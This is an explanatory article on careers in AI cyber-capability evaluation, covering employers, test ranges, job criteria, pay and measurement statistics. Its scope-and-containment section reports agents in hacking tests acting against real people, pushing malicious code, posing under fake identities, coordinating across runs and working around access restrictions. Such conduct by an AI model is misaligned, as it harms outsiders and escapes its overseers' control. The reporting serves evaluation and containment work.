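# Moving from offensive security and capture-the-flag competitions into AI safety evaluation

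## What do the teams that test AI hacking ability do?

Cyber-capability evaluation is structured testing of how well an AI model can hack. Testers give the model a target to attack, usually a simulated computer or network, record what it does, and report how far it got. The UK government has tested models this way since 2023, and the large AI companies run similar tests on their own products. They recruit some of their testers from offensive security, the trade of attacking computer systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses.

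Governments want AI hacking ability measured so they have warning of models that can break into a company's network without human help. Defenders can use such a model to find security holes and criminals can use it to get in, so the bodies that advise businesses on security need to know when one arrives. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, therefore tracks how quickly this ability is improving. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's adviser on cyber defence, which publishes guidance for businesses.

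AI companies also run these tests because their own safety rules depend on the results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold called Critical. OpenAI explained in August 2026 that a model can reach it in either of two ways. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention. The second is to devise and execute a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. General test scores cannot settle whether a model can do either, so somebody has to set up hardened targets and let it try.

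The teams take much of their vocabulary from security. Penetration testing means attacking a client's systems with permission, within an agreed scope, to find and report weaknesses. Vulnerability research means finding previously unknown flaws in software and showing whether an attacker could exploit them. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest or exercise, participants prove they have solved a challenge by finding a hidden string of characters called the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network, built to resemble a real organisation's, for practising or testing attacks.

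A language model by itself only produces text, so evaluators wrap it in an agent scaffold, software that lets it run commands, use tools and work through many steps. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance, so that a low score reflects the model and not a poor test. Results can depend heavily on the scaffold and on the budget, which is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model may read and write. Anthropic, for example, reported that models with no special training in security could succeed in multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines once they had a new toolkit.

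### The employers

AISI is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Its Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team (CAST) tests how well models can hack, act on their own and do AI research, according to AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an open call to applicants. CAST aims to give the government and its partners an accurate view of what models can do, but it cannot block a release. AISI has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not learn how companies train their models, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report published in The Star in May 2026.

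Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies the national security implications of the company's models, in areas including hacking, biological weapons and autonomous systems. An in-house team can test a model during training, but its members are judging their own employer's product. Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

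AI developers partly answer that objection by bringing in outsiders. Irregular, a private firm formerly called Pattern Labs, helped Anthropic evaluate Claude 4 in 2025 and OpenAI evaluate GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Like AISI's staff, Irregular's staff see models from rival developers, but the firm works in partnership with the companies whose models it judges. OpenAI uses such results alongside its own tests when deciding whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds.

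The US government has a comparable body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST gave no breakdown by subject, but hacking is among them. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint British and American test of a Chinese model. One part measured whether the model could develop a complete working exploit for a given vulnerability. CAISI has the smaller budget of the two institutes, about $10 million for 2026.

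There is less evidence about Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) called existing evaluations ad hoc and proposed examining the whole chain of an attack, so that evaluators could see which phases they weren't testing and where defences would help most. All six authors worked at Google DeepMind, so the company has people doing this research, but the paper alone doesn't show that it has a standing team like CAST.

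Evaluators attack targets set up for testing to find out how far a model can get. This is a different job from protecting an AI company. The companies also hire security engineers, who keep intruders out of their networks and away from their models. Evaluation also differs from testing safeguards, the training and filters that make a public model refuse harmful requests. AISI has a separate red team that tries to get past models' refusals. In spring 2026, the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

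### One test from start to finish

In a pre-deployment test, the developer gives evaluators access to a model before releasing it. Developers often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal would hide the ability that the evaluators want to measure. Evaluators have little time. For example, AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

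AISI committed early to automation because its access to models is short, as AISI's Mahmoud Ghanem explained in a February 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. In an automated run, the scaffold gives the model an objective and a machine to work from. The model issues a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model succeeds or the budget runs out. Evaluators repeat each task because the same model may succeed once and fail the next time. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model five attempts at each of its harder CTF tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and ten attempts at a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

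Meanwhile, specialists probe the model by hand. In what Ghanem calls task-based probing, an expert picks a hard task and works with the model to see what it takes to solve it. The expert may give hints between the model's commands, and the number and kind of hints show how close the model was to solving the task alone. In open-ended probing, the expert plays an unsophisticated attacker who has a goal but no plan, asks the model to explain the steps, and follows up on anything that looks worrying. AISI's specialists also graded malware by eye in 2025, because that was the fastest way to get an answer. Probing gives impressions rather than measurements, but it can catch abilities that nobody has yet written an automatic test for.

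Somebody then has to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. When there are hundreds or thousands of runs, AISI also uses automatic graders to summarise where the model got stuck. Reading the transcripts can change how a score should be interpreted. For example, AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview at first failed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial control equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. The failure therefore showed little about how well the model could attack industrial equipment. Apparent successes can also mislead, so CAST's staff check whether the model cheated.

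Finally, the teams write a report on the model's capabilities and risks. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, but it shares much of its research only with government agencies and the companies concerned. The developer may use the findings in its own decisions. After the November test, AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

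### From capture-the-flag challenges to ranges

Ghanem's talk is dated, but it gives the clearest account of why the tests look as they do. In 2023 many evaluations were graded question-and-answer exercises. AISI largely skipped these and commissioned its own CTF challenges, then adapted public ones. CTF challenges appealed partly because they are easy to grade, since a program can check whether the model's answer contains the flag by matching a string. Public challenges also came with a human baseline, because hundreds of people had already attempted them and organisers had recorded how long the first solution took. However, players publish their solutions online, so those solutions may be in a model's training data.

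A flag shows only whether a model solved the challenge, so AISI added checkpoints to score partial progress. The challenges also had more fundamental flaws. Most ran on Linux servers, while real companies use Windows and many other systems. The networks were flat, meaning that their handful of containers (lightweight simulated machines) could all reach one another, so a quick scan revealed the whole layout. The challenges had few false trails and required little patient reconnaissance, which Ghanem thought too boring for human players but very informative about a model. They seldom included defensive monitoring, so evaluators could not tell whether the model would have been caught.

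AISI built ranges from scratch instead of patching each fault separately. It ran virtual machines inside other virtual machines on powerful servers, which let it use any operating system and lay out the network as it liked. Ghanem said so few suitable ranges existed because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks. Ranges for training humans tended to demonstrate one weakness at a time, and automatically generated ones lacked a coherent story in which, for example, a document on one machine reveals the layout of another part of the network.

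Teams can now buy cyber ranges, and SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios. AISI credits the firm with helping to design and build the ranges used in AISI's own research. Ghanem said in 2025 that his team had moved away from trials with human subjects on topics like phishing, though he still saw a use for studies of how much AI helps a human attacker. AISI later commissioned one from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial, run between September 2025 and January 2026, in which 157 people attempted security challenges. The trial was designed to measure how much access to AI helps less skilled attackers.

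CAST still keeps a large suite of CTFs because a small task isolates one skill and is easy to repeat. But a model may do well at separate tasks and still fail when it has to put them in order or recover from its own mistakes. Irregular makes this point in *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a benchmark of complete attack scenarios.

### How quickly models outgrow the tests

AISI's first well-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. In April 2026 AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, though an estimate from March was 14. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports how seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 performed on The Last Ones and the seven-step Cooling Tower. Performance rose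 by roughly the same amount each time the computing budget was multiplied by a given factor, with no sign of a plateau.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. Within weeks, a newer version doubled the number of successes and also finished Cooling Tower, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By December, two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, a much harder range, the first time AISI tested them on it.

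| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
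| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network with a route through it that the designers planted. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped to review its security. The model starts on a machine with network access but no account in the company's Windows domains. It has to recover the stored, scrambled password of the research division's chief administrator account. Endpoint protection (software that watches each machine for attacks) and encrypted or signed internal traffic protect the division. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and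 cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

These results don't show that the models could do the same to a well-run company. No human or AI was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had switched off one family of Windows protections because it worked badly with virtual machines nested inside one another, the setup that Ghanem said in 2025 gave his team such close control. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. A mistake in the router's settings also removed part of the intended difficulty by letting the model pose as a machine already inside and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones. However, AISI expects that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' performance.

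Irregular's findings on GPT-6 Astra are less sweeping. In one of its test suites, FrontierCyber, models attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaw. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, but none in the hardest category. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could threaten real systems but had not successfully attacked fully hardened ones. Because the best model still fails more than half of the FrontierCyber challenges, the suite can measure improvement in the next model, whereas Zero Energy can now do so only through speed and cost.

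The smaller tasks have also become too easy to measure the strongest models. AISI estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. But only six tasks in the suite take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, the models succeed too often for it to calculate a length. Private companies report the same problem. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said its agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks.

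This makes building tests a permanent part of the evaluators' job. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote when the results came out. The next ranges will need defenders who fight back, which RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends and AISI has said it plans to add. Experts will need to spend days on the longer tasks, or the human baseline will be a guess; so far AISI has timed people on a little over a third of its small tasks. A single run costs AISI about $10 on average at a limit of 50 million tokens, but a reliable estimate takes many tasks and many repeats.

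Evaluators also have to contain the agents they test. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its evaluation work only around the start of October. By then it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and reassessed its test design.

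## What do the job postings ask for?

The three main employers ask for different skills and experience. AISI wants engineers who can program in Python and have done at least one kind of hacking. Anthropic wants deep security expertise combined with research on AI agents. OpenAI accepts depth in either security or model evaluation, as long as the candidate can work in both. None requires CTF results, though AISI accepts CTF experience as one way to qualify.

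Job postings describe the candidate an employer hoped to find. They don't show whom it hired or how many people applied, so a long list of criteria may describe someone the employer never found. Job boards also keep copies of adverts after the employer has stopped recruiting, so the dates matter.

### AISI's engineers and their head

AISI's *Cybersecurity Engineer* posting gives the most detailed description of an evaluator's job. AISI was advertising the role by mid-January 2026, and a job board reposted it around May, but it has since closed. AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, listed no open technical roles on 23 November. CAST's general call for expressions of interest was still online on 29 November, and AISI contacts respondents if a suitable job comes up.

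Engineers spend 60% of their time designing and developing evaluations. They build ranges and CTF-style challenges that a program can grade, choose metrics and interpret results. They also write agent scaffolds and equip them with hacking tools, such as software for capturing network traffic or taking compiled programs apart. They spend another 30% on infrastructure, making the test environments reliable and able to run at scale, and the remaining 10% writing up findings and following other people's research. One sample project is to add defensive monitoring and simulated users to ranges, both of which Zero Energy lacked.

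Much of this is software engineering, so AISI lists strong Python as essential, along with a strong interest in AI safety. Applicants also need proven experience in at least one of these areas:

- penetration testing
- cyber range design
- competing in CTFs or designing them
- developing automated security testing tools
- bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), vulnerability research, or discovering and patching exploits

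A CTF player with no professional security experience can therefore meet the hacking requirement, but still needs Python. AISI expects successful candidates to meet many, but not necessarily all, of its criteria. It prefers people who know virtualisation software and can write code that sets up a test environment automatically, but doesn't require either.

AISI also describes three people who would fit, all with experience beyond playing in CTFs. One is a penetration tester with at least a year's experience, strong Python and an interest in AI safety, who has designed CTF challenges or ranges. Another works for a security training platform, building vulnerable machines, challenges and the systems that deploy them. The third is a security researcher who has done vulnerability research or bug bounties and has explained findings to mixed audiences.

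AISI's requirements used to be looser. *Cyber Security researcher*, an earlier advert for similar work, didn't mention Python, and applicants could qualify in several ways, including experience of hacking or familiarity with common security tools. By April 2026, *Cyber Security Researcher, AISI* required Python, practical security experience, and experience of designing, building or running environments for security testing. Both adverts have closed.

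Candidates for the engineering role may go through an initial interview, a technical take-home test, a second interview that includes a review of the test, a third interview, and a final interview with senior staff. Candidates can use AI to help with their applications if every example is true and comes from their own experience. AISI may also use AI to summarise applications and help prioritise them against the published criteria, but people make the decisions.

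AISI set quite different requirements for the person who would lead its hacking evaluators. The *Head of Cyber and Autonomous Systems*, a job advertised in February 2026 and now closed, decides which capabilities matter, how to measure them, and how the results should change the government's view of the risk. Applicants needed experience in at least one of AI-enabled cyber operations, autonomous systems or advanced AI evaluation. They also had to show that they could design or oversee complex evaluations and connect the results to policy, and AISI tested them with live questions on research design and methodology. AISI named no hacking credential, so on paper a specialist in AI evaluation who had never done a penetration test could get the job.

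### Anthropic's change of wording

Heaton's *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (3 February 2025) advertised several jobs on the team, including one for a cyber researcher. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* gives the criteria from that period. Anthropic rewrote them for its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* (26 January 2026) and left the new criteria unchanged in March.

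| | February 2025 | January and March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Strong interest or experience in offensive security | Deep expertise in cybersecurity or security research |
| AI | Software engineering or AI research experience; familiarity with prompting models | Experience of technical research with AI agents or autonomous systems |
| CTF results | Desirable | Desirable |
| AI safety | No professional experience needed | Familiarity with the research desirable |

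The wording of Anthropic's adverts only partly supports the idea that AI research is displacing hacking competitions. Experience with agents did become more important. In 2025 Anthropic listed building scaffolds for hacking tasks among the things strong candidates might also have, whereas in 2026 research on agents is in the main list. CTF results were already in the secondary list in 2025, so they were not moved down from the main one. However, the 2026 advert drops a statement that Anthropic was particularly looking for people who had played or built CTFs and wanted to automate them. It also includes CTFs among the challenges that staff might set for an AI system.

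The security requirement rose as well. In 2025, a good programmer with a strong interest in hacking could apply, but interest alone no longer meets the main criteria. Machine learning in the narrower sense has, if anything, become less prominent. The 2025 advert listed fine-tuning a model (training it further on chosen examples) and testing a new training procedure as possible work, and neither appears in the 2026 version. All of this is based on a single rewrite of the advert, and the job changed at the same time. The 2026 version has much more about building defences, such as tools that find and patch flaws.

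Other Anthropic teams mainly want hacking experience. Anthropic's *Offensive Security Research Engineer, Safeguards*, online in May 2026, requires at least three years in penetration testing, vulnerability research or similar work, and senior-level knowledge of at least one specialism. Familiarity with language models is only desirable. The engineer studies how criminals might misuse models and develops defences, which is close to capability evaluation but not the same. Machine learning is a main criterion for Anthropic's *Research Engineer*, a January 2026 advert for a team that trains models in defensive security instead of testing them. CTF experience is desirable there too.

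Anthropic also runs a four-month AI security fellowship, open to technical people regardless of previous experience. Fellows must be fluent in Python, and experience with penetration testing and bug bounties is desirable. Applications for the May and July 2026 groups closed on 12 January. Anthropic reports that more than 40% of fellows in earlier groups received full-time offers, but does not say how many of those offers were for the Frontier Red Team.

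Anthropic, like AISI, listed no hacking credentials for its most senior cyber research job. The posting, *Lead, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, appeared in July 2026 and was still up in August. The job involves recruiting a research team, setting its direction and advising the company on matters such as who should get access to advanced capabilities.

### OpenAI's two ways in

OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* posting, online in August 2026, covers both what models can do for real attackers and whether the company's safeguards stop them. AISI gives those two jobs to separate teams. OpenAI's candidates need substantial depth in either cybersecurity or model evaluation, and enough knowledge of the other to work across both. They must also be able to write code and build practical testing tools. OpenAI doesn't mention CTFs.

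OpenAI mainly wants its security specialists to judge whether a result matters. A model may fail a policy test by producing something that an attacker could easily find elsewhere or that works too rarely to be useful. The specialist has to separate such cases from real dangers. An experienced penetration tester who has never done research on agents fits this description better than they fit Anthropic's 2026 criteria.

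OpenAI spreads related work across other departments. In February it advertised for a *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) in its Safety Systems department, and the job was still on its website in June. In July it was also advertising for a *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead* in Washington, in the department that deals with governments.

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body that studies how AI changes what attackers can do, gives CTF players more explicit credit. Its advert for an Offensive Security Researcher, which closed on 28 June 2026, listed a CTF record as acceptable evidence of research output, alongside publications and software. Deep machine-learning expertise was welcome but not required.

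### Pay

Anthropic changed the pay for its Frontier Red Team role more often than it changed the criteria. In April 2026, it cut the top of the pay range from $850,000 to $485,000 but kept the criteria the same. The role was still on a job board in mid-June.

| Employer and role | Date | Annual pay | Place | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Cybersecurity Engineer | January–May 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 | London | Closed |
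| AISI, Head of Cyber and Autonomous Systems | February 2026 | £105,000 | London | Closed |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team (Cyber) | February 2025 | $280,000–$340,000 | San Francisco or Seattle | Replaced |
| Anthropic, same team | January 2026 | $350,000–$850,000 | San Francisco | Replaced |
| Anthropic, same team | March 2026 | $320,000–$850,000 | San Francisco | Replaced |
| Anthropic, same team | April 2026 | $320,000–$485,000 | San Francisco | Last seen June 2026 |
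| Anthropic, Lead | July 2026 | $485,000–$690,000 | San Francisco | Last seen August 2026 |
| OpenAI, Red Team Specialist | August 2026 | $198,000–$320,000 plus equity | San Francisco or Seattle | Last seen August 2026 |
| OpenAI, Researcher | February 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 plus equity | San Francisco | Last seen June 2026 |

At $1.30 to the pound, AISI's maximum would be about $190,000, below the bottom of OpenAI's lowest range and far below Anthropic's. AISI still pays well for a British public body. The Turing Institute, by comparison, offered £45,505 to £51,465.

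AISI pays a civil-service base salary plus a technical allowance. In its latest figures, Level 4 staff get a base of £48,540 and an allowance of £36,460 to £46,460, for a total of £85,000 to £95,000. The allowance is ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like. Over successive adverts, the lowest base has risen from £35,720 to £40,850, but the allowance has shrunk by the same amount, so the lowest total has stayed at £65,000.

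AISI's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary, not of the total. But its April researcher advert listed a contribution of £24,624 on a salary of £85,000, which is 28.97% of the total. On the base salary alone, it would have been about £12,300.

The head's salary is also odd. AISI offered £105,000 for the job, £40,000 less than the most it would pay an engineer.

### Location, nationality and vetting

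AISI wanted its engineers full time for at least 24 months, with several days a week in its Whitehall office. An earlier version of the job allowed a four-day week. Anthropic and OpenAI set no minimum stay. OpenAI expects three days a week in the office, and Anthropic at least a quarter of the time. Anthropic's March 2026 role was only in San Francisco, and new staff had to move there before starting. The team was more spread out in 2025, when Heaton was working from London, although the cyber job he advertised was in San Francisco or Seattle. Anthropic's security fellows can work in London for £2,310 a week, but the company doesn't sponsor visas for them. It does sponsor visas for permanent staff, though not for every role or candidate.

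AISI's adverts are inconsistent about nationality. On its careers page, AISI says it can hire almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor visas, and the engineer advert was similarly open. But the adverts for the head and the April researcher ruled out visa sponsorship and broadly limited applications to British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in Britain, and certain European and Turkish nationals with established rights there. The restrictive wording is the same in both adverts and looks like the department's standard text. The researcher and engineer jobs are nearly identical, so an applicant from elsewhere could have been eligible for one and not the other.

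Every new engineer must pass a criminal record check and the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, the government's basic pre-employment check. AISI also strongly prefers people who are eligible for a Counter Terrorist Check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, but it may still hire someone straight from abroad who cannot yet get this clearance. Some roles need a higher level of clearance. The Turing Institute required eligibility for Developed Vetting, which usually takes ten years' residence, and asked applicants to state their birthplace and any other nationalities in the covering letter.

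### Loans from other parts of government

Serving civil servants can join AISI on loan, with a post in their home department to return to. Staff of accredited non-departmental public bodies, which are public organisations outside the ministries, can join on secondment. AISI described these arrangements in its adverts for the head and the April researcher. Before applying, applicants must get their employer's agreement to release them. For civil servants, the two departments and the applicant then settle the terms, including the applicant's grade on return.

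AISI doesn't say in its adverts whether this route is open to hackers from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, or from the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, though it would be an obvious way to bring them in. AISI names neither organisation in its description of the route and doesn't specify whether their staff count as civil servants for this purpose.

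## Which parts of hacking experience carry over, and which do not?

Experienced hackers can already do much of an evaluator's job. They can build a target, follow an attack through its steps and judge whether the result would matter to a real attacker. Penetration testers also have the habit of staying within an agreed scope, which evaluators turned out to need badly in 2026. Hackers usually have less practice at turning a batch of test runs into a measurement.

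### Skills that transfer

Experience building vulnerable machines carries over most directly. People who write CTF challenges or training labs know how to plant a flaw, check that the intended route works and search for unintended shortcuts. A cyber range needs the same checks on more machines. Challenge designers learn to look for faults like the router mistake in AISI's Zero Energy range, which let models skip part of the intended difficulty.

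A tester who has seen attacks fail because of a firewall, a typo or the wrong software version can often tell from a transcript whether a model lacked the right idea or just got a detail wrong. The same experience helps expose false successes. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that some entrants in picoCTF, a student contest run by Carnegie Mellon University, let AI agents submit answers that nobody had checked. The agents had copied made-up flags from websites that claimed to hold the solutions. A real flag copied from a website would be worse for an evaluator, because an automatic grader would accept it.

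Some failures have no human equivalent, though. In a 2025 network-defence contest, Anthropic's Claude could never log on to one server because it displayed an animated aquarium to everyone who connected. The animation was made of text characters, which filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. A fresh copy of the model then took over with a summary that left out what the previous copy had been trying to do. Someone who knew only about hacking might have recorded this as a failure to get into the server.

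Knowledge of real attackers helps with threat modelling, which means working out who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Evaluators need this to choose tasks worth testing and to judge whether a model's output would give a criminal anything new.

Penetration testers have an advantage over pure CTF players in checking and explaining results. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) points out that a correct flag confirms that a player has solved a challenge, while a tester has to decide whether an apparent flaw is real. Data that looks exposed may be public on purpose, for example. CTF players can also skip the write-up, but testers spend much of their time on a report that explains what they found, how serious it is and why the client should care. Briefing a minister or a company's safety staff takes the same skills.

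### What hackers have to learn

Hackers know which tools an attack needs, but they may not know how to get a model to use them well. At picoCTF in 2025, Anthropic found that Claude progressed most slowly when a researcher typed the challenges into the chat website. It did far better with access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. An evaluator who tried only the chat website would have underestimated the model. Building a good scaffold also involves less familiar choices, such as how much of a tool's output to show the model and when to have it summarise its progress.

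Some CTF players now learn this by competing. Include Security reports that the winning team at the 2026 BSides San Francisco contest ran several models on each challenge at once, with another model passing useful discoveries between them. But a contest team only wants the flag, so it can change the prompt, swap models or give hints halfway through. An evaluator who does that can't tell which change made the difference, or compare the score with that of last month's model. Experimental design means deciding in advance what counts as success, how many runs to make and what budget each one gets, and then changing only the thing under study.

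Statistics requires a bigger change of habit. A penetration tester needs only one working attack to prove that a flaw exists and the client must fix it, however many attempts failed first. An evaluator has to estimate how often the model succeeds.

### An invented example

Suppose a model attacks a simulated company network ten times and captures the flag three times. The observed success rate is 30%, but ten runs are too few to pin down the true rate. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard way of showing the uncertainty in a proportion, runs from about 11% to 60%. If evaluators repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated should contain the true rate. For *n* runs with an observed rate *p*, and *z* = 1.96, the limits are:

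(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With 30 successes in 100 runs, the observed rate is still 30%, but the interval narrows to about 22–40%. Ten times as many runs reduce its width to a little over a third of the original.

The success rate matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. At 11% per attempt, the chance is 69%. In practice, an early failure may alert the defenders.

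Bad runs can make a model look more or less capable than it is. Suppose a model succeeds in three of ten runs, but the transcripts show that two of those successes used a solution it found online. Those two runs don't show whether it could have solved the task itself, and excluding them leaves one success in eight. If instead all three successes were genuine but a broken tool ruined four of the seven failed runs, excluding those four leaves three successes in six.

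| Invented case | Valid successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11%–60% |
| No faults, more runs | 30 of 100 | 30% | 22%–40% |
| Leaked solution behind two successes | 1 of 8 | 13% | 2%–47% |
| Broken tool behind four failures | 3 of 6 | 50% | 19%–81% |

More runs won't fix a solution that is available online or a tool that is broken. If the solution stays online, 100 runs will give a narrow confidence interval around the wrong success rate. If evaluators check only failed runs for broken tools and discard the ones they find, they inflate the success rate, so they need one rule for invalid runs that covers successes too. It is usually better to fix the fault and start again.

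Both problems occur in practice. Public CTF solutions can end up in training data. In their first defence contest of 2025, Anthropic's researchers accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of a command-line tool, which hurt its performance.

Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs, and its newer version in six of ten. Two equally good models, each with a 45% chance of success per run, would differby three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons, so the doubling alone is weak evidence of improvement. Partial scores give more information from the same ten runs. AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

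### Scope and containment

According to Include Security, straying outside the agreed scope of a penetration test can be disastrous, while a CTF player who breaks the rules probably risks no more than disqualification. In 2026, evaluators found that they had to set and enforce limits for models too.

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models to compare a new range with an existing one. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

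AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and they did not break out of the test environment. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the task instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the agent's scope, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so the activity, which began on 25 July, continued until general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July.

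AISI's new checks include whether each task is correctly specified and whether the intended route works, which any careful challenge designer would also check. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

The incident also made the test a less reliable measurement. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, which violates an assumption of the Wilson interval.

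Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have internet access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environments. In one scenario, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. Evaluators therefore need to check every network path before a test and make sure the names they invent don't belong to anybody.

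The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, were much less severe, and some came from everyday use inside the company. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). An agent may treat a restriction as one more obstacle to get round, so evaluators have to set a scope for any test that touches the live web, even one unrelated to hacking.

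A penetration tester can bring the habit of defining a scope, but may have less experience of building a network that enforces it on someone else. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet in the July cases if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope. But the Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends threat modelling of the agent itself, passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsals of an emergency shutdown. In October 2026, AISI also concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

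### What a CTF record still proves

In 2025, AI models were good at hacking contests but not the best. Anthropic entered Claude in seven, where it often finished in the top quarter. It came 297th of 10,460 teams at picoCTF, but solved nothing at PlaidCTF or in the qualifier for DEF CON, two of the hardest contests. That spring, Hack The Box, a company that sells hacking contests and training, ran a contest between AI agents and human teams. Five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges, according to Kearns and colleagues.

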